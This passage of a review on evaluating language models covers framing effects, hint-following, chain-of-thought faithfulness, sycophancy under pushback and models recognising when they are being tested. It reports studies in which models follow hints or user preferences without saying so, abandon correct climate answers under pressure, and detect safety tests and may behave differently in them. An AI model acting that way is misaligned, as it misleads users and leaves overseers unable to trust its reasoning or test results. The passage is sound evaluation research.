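Ge and colleagues think mathematical training is the main cause of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose like a payoff maximiser when the prompt stated the probabilities, while the conversational Qwen2.5-7B did not, and pairs of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models differed in a similar way. But models trained this way also tend to work through a problem before answering, which may explain part of the difference. A conversational model that has to reply with only "A" or "B" cannot write out a calculation. Some prompts asked for the choice "plus" a mathematical explanation, so a model could choose first and calculate afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two orders. Asking conversational models to calculate before choosing would show how much of the difference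 is due to training.

Presenting the gambles as lists of past payoffs made every model's choices less like those of the payoff maximiser. The change was modest for most of the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Some of this change may be a reasonable response to the lists. If someone draws 20 payoffs at random for each option in the third pair, A has the higher average about 41% of the time, even though B pays more in the long run. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's choice with the averages in the list it saw.

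### Six models and seven information cards

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) measured the framing gap in choices much closer to the original disease problem. They tested whether the gap shrinks when a model can read more about the options. The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saved a third of the total. The risky option saved everything or nothing, with a one-in-three chance of saving everything in two scenarios and a chance of between 10% and 50% in the others.

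Originally, the outbreak and fund scenarios described outcomes only as gains, and the storm and wildfire scenarios only as losses. A model that was more cautious with lives than with equipment could therefore have shown a gap even if the wording had no effect. To prevent this, the study added a second version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording.

The six models made 11,519 choices without extended reasoning. Before each choice, a model could open at most 0, 2, 3 or 4 of seven information cards, on topics such as cost, reliability and the worst case. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with each topic weighted equally in both wordings.

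| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Every model had a large gap with no cards and a smaller one with two. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap was larger with four cards than with two.

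Because a gap that isn't statistically significant is not necessarily small, Chandramouli and Gernand used an equivalence threshold, counting a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. GPT-4.1's gap with four cards met this standard, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.4 points. GPT-4o's gap was only slightly larger but did not meet it, because its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.6. Of the 18 combinations of a model and a nonzero card limit, two had negligible gaps, ten showed a clear gap of at least 10 points, and six were inconclusive. The team chose 10 points as a judgement about what matters in practice, after running the first 360 trials but before running the rest.

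The cards were slanted towards the safe option. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, such as delays, side effects and the number of people a failure would affect, and the models usually began the cards with reliability and the worst case. With cards, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so a general push towards safety would mainly raise the rate under loss wording. That would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

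Gemini's results suggest that this happened. Its gap fell by about three-quarters from no cards to four, but in both conditions loss wording multiplied the odds of a safe choice by about 0.12. That multiplier lowers a safe-choice rate of 90% to 52%, but a rate of 99% only to 92%. Part of the drop in the gap between no cards and two may also come from the prompt format, because with no cards the model answered in a single turn. A fair test of extra information would need cards that favour each option equally, and irrelevant cards to keep the format constant.

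The gap also depended on the exact wording. With no cards, each model's gap varied across the original wording and two paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. The study also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. Those who opened at most one card had a gap of 19 points, but the gain scenarios always came first, so this gap could be due to the order or the topic. Besides the cards, another possible remedy is to standardise how the prompt states probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues found reduced the effect of framing on high-stakes advice.

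### Framing questions that have a correct answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with correct answers, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether either choice was reasonable. The questions are based on 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics. In the first three fields, each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain in a small claims court. The question might be "Is this a courts question?", where the answer is yes, or "Is this a consumer question?", where it is no. Some versions also mention a fact that seems to support the named answer. The suggestion here is part of the question, while the next section covers pressure from a user's stated opinion.

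The team tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and had them answer directly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 55% to 62% with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question named the correct option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. The next table shows the share of cases in which a model got every version right.

| Model | Correct option named | Wrong option named | Difference in points |
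|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.2% | 23.1% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% | 51.5% | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 18.6% | 58.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.8% | 47.3% | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.2% | 17.6% | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.8% | 38.8% | 34.0 |

The larger models did much better than the smaller ones when the question named a wrong option and somewhat worse when it named the correct one. The smaller models therefore probably got some of the questions naming the correct option right because they tended to agree with whatever option was named. An evaluator who looked only at those questions would have concluded that the smaller models were better.

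On yes-or-no questions, no model got every version of even one case right. This is less bad than it sounds, because each case had more than 54 versions and some were ambiguous. If someone asks "This is not a courts question, correct?", the answer "No" could mean that it is not a courts question or that the statement is wrong. A small claims case against a shop could also reasonably count as both a courts question and a consumer question. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because the model has to pick one option.

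Framing also affects arithmetic. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) asked six models in May 2025 to compare quantities, such as the amounts two people spent, and answer "more", "less" or "equal". The prompts were worded neutrally or included one of those three words. "More" was the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 problems, and the team measured drift towards "more" as the share of those 213 on which a model gave that answer. With neutral wording at the start of the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made this mistake on 56 of them (26%), while the smallest Qwen model made it on 93%.

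Including a comparative word in the prompt generally pushed answers towards that word. Larger models drifted less, though still noticeably when the prompt suggested the amounts were equal. Letting the models reason freely before answering brought most of the rates below 30%. When they had to give their reasoning and answer in a fixed format, some of the remaining errors were correct calculations described from the other person's side. A model might work out that the second person spent more and then write that the first person spent less. Shafiei and colleagues counted this as an error, although the model had understood the problem.

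Information carried by the frame cannot justify a framing effect when the prompt lacks the facts needed to answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used scenarios in which "Unknown" was the correct answer whether the question asked about a good quality or a bad one. Averaged across eight small open models, bias towards stereotypes was about twice as large when the question asked about a bad quality. A fairness test that used only the positive questions would have missed much of this bias.

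Negation can have an even larger effect, but the cause is harder to identify. In the ethical dilemmas used by Elkins and Chun, small open models disagreed 71% of the time that a person should take the action and 80% of the time that the person should not. Elkins and Chun suggest that such models overlook the word "not", which would make the two rates equal, close to the observed result. A habit of disagreeing with any proposal would produce similar figures, as would treating the action as optional. Among commercial models, the average gap between the most and least favourable phrasing was 71 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.1 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it was 48 points without reasoning and 23 with it.

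### Existing policies and new ones

A prompt can also frame a choice as keeping things as they are or changing them. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports on a study by Wynes, Shah and Milardović at the University of Waterloo. In one of the study's dilemmas, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when told it was already policy.

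The policy part of the study had 24 scenarios, each with the cost set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses. They recommended going ahead with an existing plan about 70% of the time and with a new one about 34% of the time. Those percentages imply that the odds of recommending a plan were about 4.5 times as high when it already existed. The study's figure is 7.5, presumably because its statistical model compares responses to similar dilemmas. Advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the same preference.

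This change does not preserve meaning as strictly as a paraphrase does. If a policy already exists, somebody probably once judged it worthwhile, and people may have made plans around it. Repealing it has costs that never introducing it would have avoided. A sensible adviser could therefore favour existing policies to some extent. But if a chatbot accepted any cost up to a fixed limit, the averages would correspond to a limit of 70% for existing plans and 34% for new ones. Such a large difference is hard to justify without a specific reason in the prompt. An evaluator could test how much of it comes from reasonable assumptions by stating that the policy began yesterday, nobody has adapted to it, and repeal costs nothing.

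### Famous problems and new scenarios

The training text of most large models probably includes the disease problem many times, along with explanations that the two versions are equivalent. A model may answer both versions the same way because it recognises the problem. It would then look immune to framing but could still show a large gap on an unfamiliar choice. Recognition could instead widen the gap on the disease problem if the model repeats the majority choices reported in textbooks.

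In the study of information cards, two models answered the outbreak scenario differently from the others. When cards were available and the prompt said that 400 people would die, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both chose it at least 96% of the time. Excluding the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards would have been at most one point for GPT-4.1 and three for GPT-4o. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the models may have recognised a familiar problem or reacted to the explicit mention of deaths, but they did not test either explanation.

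New scenarios guard against recognition only if they differ enough from the original. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them. The storm, fund and wildfire scenarios have new topics but keep the number 600 and a safe option that preserves one third, so a model could still recognise the pattern. An evaluator could also change the numbers, for example by offering a choice between saving 210 of 840 patients for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving them all, which keeps the averages equal. If a model has almost no framing gap on the original problem but a large one on this version, it has probably memorised the original. A third version, about 840 seedlings instead of patients, would show whether the mention of deaths matters. Keeping some of these scenarios unpublished helps, because later models may train on any that appear online.

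## Suggested answers, user disagreement and the model's stated reasons

Prompts often contain someone's answer to the question. For example, a student may add "I think it's C", a web page the model looked up may give a figure, or a user may reply "That's wrong" to a correct answer. If the model's answer then changes, the evaluator has to ask whether the suggestion caused the change, whether the change was warranted, and whether the model's chain of thought mentions the suggestion.

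A model can be right to change its answer even when the new answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives option B a 60% chance of being correct, C 20%, and A and D 10% each, and the prompt adds that an expert believes the answer is C. If such experts are right 90% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other options, the probability of C rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02 + 0.007) = 87%, and the model should switch. If they are right only 40% of the time, C rises to 33%, B remains ahead at 50%, and the model should keep its answer. Most experiments use wrong suggestions so that researchers can tell whether the model followed the suggestion or solved the problem. Accuracy then falls whenever the model defers, including when deferring was reasonable.

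Even if the switch was sensible, a chain of thought that gives only physics arguments for C, with no mention of the expert, omits the deciding factor.

### Running the same item with and without the hint

The counterfactual test shows whether a hint changes the model's answer. The evaluator runs an item without a hint, runs it again with a hint that names one of the wrong options, and counts the hint as influential if the answer moves to that option. The acknowledgement rate, which many papers call the faithfulness rate, is the share of these influenced cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

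Some answers would move to the hinted option even without the hint. Suppose two runs of the same four-option prompt give different answers on 9% of items, with the changes spread evenly over the three other options. About 3% of items will then move to the hinted option by chance. If 27% move to it when the hint is present, the hint accounts for 24 percentage points. Chance changes also lower the measured acknowledgement rate, because the hint didn't cause them and the model has no reason to mention it. If 60% of the chains of thought in the 27% mention the hint, and none of the chance cases do, the corrected rate is 0.60 × 27/24 = 67.5%.

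### Six hints and twelve open models

This line of experiments began with a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or solved examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint on MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

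Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 MMLU and 198 GPQA questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all naming the same wrong option. Each hint was therefore tested 5,976 times (12 models × 498 questions). Young used two classifiers to determine whether a reasoning chain acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

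| Hint | Answers moved to the hinted option | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
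| A data field labelled as the answer key names this option | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| No added text, but the option moves to position A | 186 (3%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Young did not subtract changes due to chance, but the 186 changes in the last row give a rough upper limit on them, because that count also includes any preference for the first position. If chance produced 186 cases in every row and none of those chains mentioned the hint, Sonnet's rate would rise from 35.5% to about 50% for the claim about an earlier conversation, but only from 79.4% to 84% for the stolen answer. The lowest figure in the table is therefore low partly because that hint seldom changed the answer.

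The choice of classifier matters more. Overall, Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases and the other classifier in 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the two differ by 43 points, enough to move this hint from second least acknowledged to most acknowledged. This is probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain containing "the professor thinks C, but let me check", followed by an argument for C, would count as an acknowledgement under the phrase search but might not under Sonnet.

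Some models' rankings differ widely between the two classifiers, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 with Sonnet as the classifier and first with the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth. Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last with both, at just under 40%, so that result is more reliable. Nobody checked either classifier against human readers. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues measured a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young measured 74.8% using more explicit hints, a different classifier and possibly an updated version of the model.

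Many users see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the chain of thought does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 responses from the same experiment in which the model had chosen the hinted option. In 55.4% of them, a keyword appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. Another 32.4% had a keyword in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. None of GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained a keyword, although 93% of its chains of thought did.

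This gap probably overstates how much the models withheld. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a one-letter reply cannot mention the hint. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", could also appear in a long chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. Still, the gap means that checking whether a model acknowledges a hint requires its chain of thought, which the makers of some commercial models show only as a summary or not at all.

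### Preferences in a message or a tool result

A model that works as an agent may learn from an email or a file what someone wants to hear, even if nobody says it in the conversation. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether it matters where such a cue appears and how directly it is worded. They wrote 100 scenarios on five kinds of preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue either summarized the user's preference plainly or revealed it through raw material such as emails, notes or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that the team had written into the conversation. With two possible preferences per scenario, this gave 5,000 prompts, plus 100 without a cue.

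The team ran 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. For each model, they calculated how often the answer followed the preference and how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. Mentioning the preference was not enough. The two rates combine as

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain records the decision)

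If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those chains record the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

In all 15 models, chains of thought recorded the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool result, and more often when the cue was a plain summary than when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. When the tool result contained raw material, unrecorded adoption was about 25% for two of the largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, at their lower reasoning settings.

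Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models to state how each source had shaped their answer narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because results for user messages got worse. Telling models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

The design leaves some doubt about how often the cue changed the answer. On average across the models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue. But each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would also match it half the time. The team reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue. Some of the remaining matches may be coincidences, in which the model made no decision to follow the cue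 that could appear in its chain of thought. Reporting how often answers took the opposite side would show how many. Coincidences are unlikely to explain gaps as wide as OLMo's, but they could explain part of the narrower ones.

The study does not address whether the tailoring was justified. Gema and colleagues point out that adjusting an explanation to a user's expertise can be good practice, but their measure counts this the same way as adjusting a political judgement.

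### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought are informative despite such omissions, especially when a model needs complex reasoning to use the influence. Its reasoning is that a model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence while producing one token, so it has to write out part of any long enough calculation. The chain can leave out the hint "the answer is C" because using it takes almost no calculation. If a clue takes ten steps to decode, the model is more likely to need to write some of those steps in the chain.

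This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the hint experiments that chains of thought are useless for catching a model with an elaborate plan. It helps little with suggested answers, because a model doesn't need to work anything out to be influenced by a user's opinion. Gema and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their results may not hold for tasks in which applying the cue takes long reasoning.

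They also measured how much the chain helps a monitor, a second model that reads a transcript and scores how far the answer was tailored. The measure was the probability that a tailored answer gets a higher score than an untailored one, where 0.5 is guessing. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, this probability was 0.71 to 0.73 when the monitor could read the chain. For these simple cues, reading the chain added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

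A different objection is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Lie to Me* cites Zaman and Srivastava, who showed this. Perhaps the professor's opinion made the model examine C more closely and find an argument that it then relied on. The chain would report that argument accurately and omit only what prompted the search. Another study that Young cites fits this reading. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that can confirm a helpful hint by its own work has less reason to mention it.

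Part of the disagreement is about what "faithfulness" means. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, note that researchers have used the word for whether the final answer depends on the chain of thought, whether the chain mentions the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer, and whether its individual steps affect the outcome. A chain can pass the first test and fail the second. An evaluator can check the first by removing the hint from the prompt, keeping the written argument up to its conclusion, and seeing whether the model still answers C. If it does, the argument is enough to produce that answer without the hint.

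But the hint may still have decided which argument the model wrote. However faithfulness is defined, the model answered B without the hint and C with it. Someone who reads the chain of thought as an independent second opinion, such as a doctor who has told the model their own diagnosis, will take agreement as confirmation even though it partly repeats what they told the model. The objection is therefore a reason not to call the model deceptive, but the influence is still worth measuring. Leaving the hint out of the chain of thought also doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness by comparing the earlier steps a model relies on with the steps it logically needs, and found only weak or inconsistent links with correctness.

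### Disagreement after a correct answer

A suggestion can also come after the model has answered. Sycophancy here means yielding to pressure without evidence. A model is sycophantic if it changes its answer because the user repeats "no" more firmly, but not if it does so because the user points out an arithmetic mistake.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers tested 15 models by challenging their correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model yielded to the pressure, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*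 (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. The best models had answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly.

"Every model gave way" means that each model yielded on some questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points from around 90%, so the models kept well over half of their correct answers. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, but this is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. If both figures describe the same conversations, simple disagreement lowered accuracy by about 0.8 × 33 = 26 points, and expertise and invented evidence together lowered it by about seven more.

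The 26-point drop is strong evidence of sycophancy, because a bare "I don't think that's right" gives almost no reason to abandon established science, though some of the drop may be due to chance. The further seven-point drop is harder to interpret. Models faced the later challenges only on answers they had kept after the first one. These were probably their most confident answers, so the small further drop does not show that fabricated evidence is harmless.

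The University of Arizona tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations that repeated false statements. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which is partly reasonable, since a model with less information about a subject should give more weight to what it is told. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which was unjustified because the evidence had not changed.

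In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic replies, so its rank reflects the scoring more than the model's behavior. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected 100% of their errors when given a second chance. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that reversed itself at every challenge would also correct all its errors, but it would abandon all its correct answers too. A test of pushback therefore has to include both wrong and right first answers.

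### Varying evidence and pressure separately

In the climate test, pressure and apparent evidence increased together, so the results cannot show which of the two moved the later answers. A design that varies them independently can. Suppose a traveller gives the model a timetable and asks for the earliest train, and the model correctly chooses the 9:10. The traveller then replies in one of four ways:

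- calmly and without evidence: "I don't think that's right."
- insistently and without evidence: "No. I've said this twice now. It's wrong."
- calmly and with evidence: "The notice here says the 9:10 doesn't run on Sundays, and today is Sunday."
- insistently and with the same evidence.

Given the evidence, a different train is the right answer, so the model should change its answer in the last two cases and keep it in the first two. The next table gives invented results for two models. Each cell shows the share of 100 conversations in which the model changed its answer.

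| | Model P, calm | Model P, insistent | Model Q, calm | Model Q, insistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 10% | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| Good evidence | 60% | 90% | 90% | 92% |

The effect of pressure is the average difference between insistent and calm replies. It is (40 + 30)/2 = 35 points for model P and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 points for model Q. The effect of evidence is the average difference between the rows, which is (50 + 40)/2 = 45 points for P and (86 + 86)/2 = 86 points for Q. With 100 separate conversations per cell, P's two effects each have a standard error of about four points, so even this small test could distinguish the models.

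A test that escalates from a calm reply without evidence to an insistent reply with evidence uses only two of the four cells. P would go from 10% to 90% and Q from 4% to 92%, so they would look almost the same, although P often gives in to insistence and Q hardly ever does.

Each conversation should receive only one of the four replies. If the same conversation received all four in turn, the later cells would contain only answers that had not changed after the earlier replies. A fifth condition, in which the user neutrally asks the model to answer again, measures how often the answer changes by chance. If the answer changed in 4% of those conversations, Q's result for calm disagreement without evidence would be due entirely to chance.

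A claim of expertise, such as "I'm a signalling engineer", adds social pressure but is also some evidence if true, so it is best treated as a third factor. Fabricated evidence poses a similar problem because the model often cannot check it. An invented study should barely shift a model's answers about carbon dioxide, where the existing evidence is overwhelming, but it could reasonably shift its answer about the population of a small town. People therefore need to rate the evidence before evaluators test any model, as with stray remarks in word problems. Without these ratings, developers might lower a sycophancy score by training a model to ignore corrections.

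### Good arguments for either answer

Young's results show no consistent tendency for more capable models to be harder to sway. Hints had both their strongest and weakest effects on models with high accuracy. They changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers 44.6% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5's 20.2%, and without hints the two models scored 84.6% and 86.8%. The least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B, changed its answers 26.3% of the time. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of the variance in acknowledgement rate. According to Sonnet, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models acknowledged hints more often than their predecessors, but two pairs of models are only suggestive evidence. The ARENA project likewise found no general trend in sycophancy.

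A more capable model's chain of thought is harder to interpret, even if hints influence its answers just as often. When a weak model follows a hint to a wrong answer, its argument often contains a mistake that a careful reader can catch, such as a misapplied formula. A more capable model can argue well for whichever answer the hint suggested by including only the considerations that favour it. The more convincing a model's arguments are in general, the less a reader can tell from a convincing argument whether the hint determined the answer. This is an inference from what more capable models can do, and no study described here measures it directly.

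An evaluator can test whether a model argues convincingly for wrong answers by running the same item twice, with a hint suggesting answer B in one run and answer C in the other. Suppose two models each follow both hints on 40 of 200 items, and readers who haven't seen the hints judge the 80 resulting chains of thought from each model. They find 20 of the weaker model's chains convincing and 70 of the stronger model's. B and C cannot both be right, so at least 40 of each model's 80 chains argue for a wrong answer. The readers were therefore convinced by at least 30 of the stronger model's wrong arguments. The hints swayed both models equally often, but anyone who judged the models by their reasoning would trust the stronger one far more.

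Like other paired tests, this one needs no answer key, so it also works for advice. If a model recommends surgery to a user who seems to favour surgery, and physiotherapy to one with the same symptoms who seems to favour physiotherapy, the evaluator can see that the user's preference decided the recommendation without knowing which treatment is better. But the evaluator must check that the preference wasn't a good reason for the recommendation, as it may be when the two treatments work about equally well.

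## Models that recognise they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested. It can make the model's behaviour depend on signs in the context that a prompt is a test. Four lettered answer options are an obvious sign, while a company name that sounds invented or a password left in an open file is a subtler one. Evaluators, like users, have preferences, and a model that guesses them may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

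A model that detects a test may mention it, change its behaviour, do both, or do neither, so evidence of detection, mention or changed behaviour is not evidence of the other two.

| What the model does | How evaluators measure it | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the test | Ask it to sort prompts into tests and real use, or look for a difference in its internal activity | Whether it would notice without being asked |
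| Says so | Search its chain of thought and its answer | Whether it also noticed when it said nothing |
| Acts on it | Run the same task with signs of a test added or removed | Whether those signs also changed what the task seemed to require |

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give a misleading picture of how well it recognises tests. In an automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, says the company attributed this more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests. If a model starts declining requests with "this looks like a test, but I wouldn't do it anyway", the count will rise even if the model is no better at spotting tests.

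### How detection grows

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave frontier models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92. The models were also far better than chance at identifying what a test was for, which matters more than whether they notice the test.

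Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition in models' internal activity instead of asking the models. They ran pairs of prompts through each model, one suggesting a test and one suggesting ordinary use, and took the average difference in activity at each layer. They then checked how well that difference separated 400 new prompts of the two kinds, scoring each model by how far the AUROC at its best layer was from 0.5, the level expected by chance. Across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, this score rose with size. They describe the rise as a power law, meaning that multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the score by another fixed factor.

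The upward trend is plausible, but the exact curve is doubtful. The paper reports 15 models but lists only ten in the four families it kept, and only the Gemma family has more than two sizes. The team left out the Qwen models, whose signal did not rise with size. The curve also can't continue for long, because an AUROC can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The signal also depended on the prompt's format. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was much stronger with the default chat template than with two alternatives.

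Chaudhary and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's internal activity contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but a model may contain information that it never uses. They also suggest that the curve could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, which would take several further steps to establish.

Evaluation awareness can rise faster than model size alone would explain. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The finding comes from a lab called Neo Research. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its chain of thought that a scenario was probably fictional. New training methods could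 produce such a jump, but so could longer chains of thought, which give a model more room to comment on whether it is being tested.

### From format to content

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied which signs models rely on. They gave six open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, prompts from tests and from ordinary use, and told the models to say which kind each prompt was and to explain why. Llama-3.3-70B then sorted the explanations, using four categories from Needham and colleagues:

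- format, such as multiple-choice options or stiff, formal questions
- artificial material, such as mock websites or oversimplified variable names
- memory of a benchmark, such as recognising a GSM8K problem
- inference about purpose, where the model works out that someone is checking a particular ability

In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial material made up over 90% of the reasons. In those with close to 12 billion, their share fell to about 60%, while memory and inference about purpose rose to about 35%.

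A second measurement, which does not use the models' explanations, is consistent with this. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to two models' verdict of "evaluation". In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The larger model seems to have drawn on more of the prompt. But they built these prompts around format and artificial material, so the measurement cannot show whether the larger model was inferring a purpose.

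The team also tried two ways to stop the models from seeing prompts as tests. In the first, another model rewrote the prompt to remove telltale phrases. In the second, called steering, the team shifted the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with tests. The table shows how many of 200 prompts each model reclassified from "evaluation" to real use.

| Model | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
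|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |

Rewriting changed the model's verdict from "test" to "real use" on an average of 54% of prompts for the three smallest models and 42.5% for the three largest. The paper calls these figures "behavioral flip rates", but this verdict was the only behaviour that changed. Steering might also have made the models answer "real use" more often regardless of the prompt, which would raise the figures without making any test more convincing.

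These results don't establish how frontier models detect tests. All six models are small, and the main finding relies on the reasons they gave, which the experiments with hints showed may not be the real ones. Asking the models directly whether a prompt was a test also raised a possibility they might not otherwise have considered. Half of the prompts came from GSM8K or WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and a model could tell those two sources apart just by distinguishing school arithmetic from chat.

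### What rewording leaves in place

If larger models do rely more on content to recognise tests, the usual methods of testing prompt sensitivity will miss part of the problem. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can remove the lettered options and the formal tone, but it leaves the situation unchanged, so a model can still infer from it that it is being tested. For example, a scenario in which an agent happens to find its manager's secret emails is suspicious however it is worded.

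As a hypothetical example, suppose a model replies honestly 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't, and the prompt's wording affects its honesty only by changing how likely it is to suspect a test.

| Prompt | Runs in which the model suspects a test | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Formal original | 90% | 92.5% |
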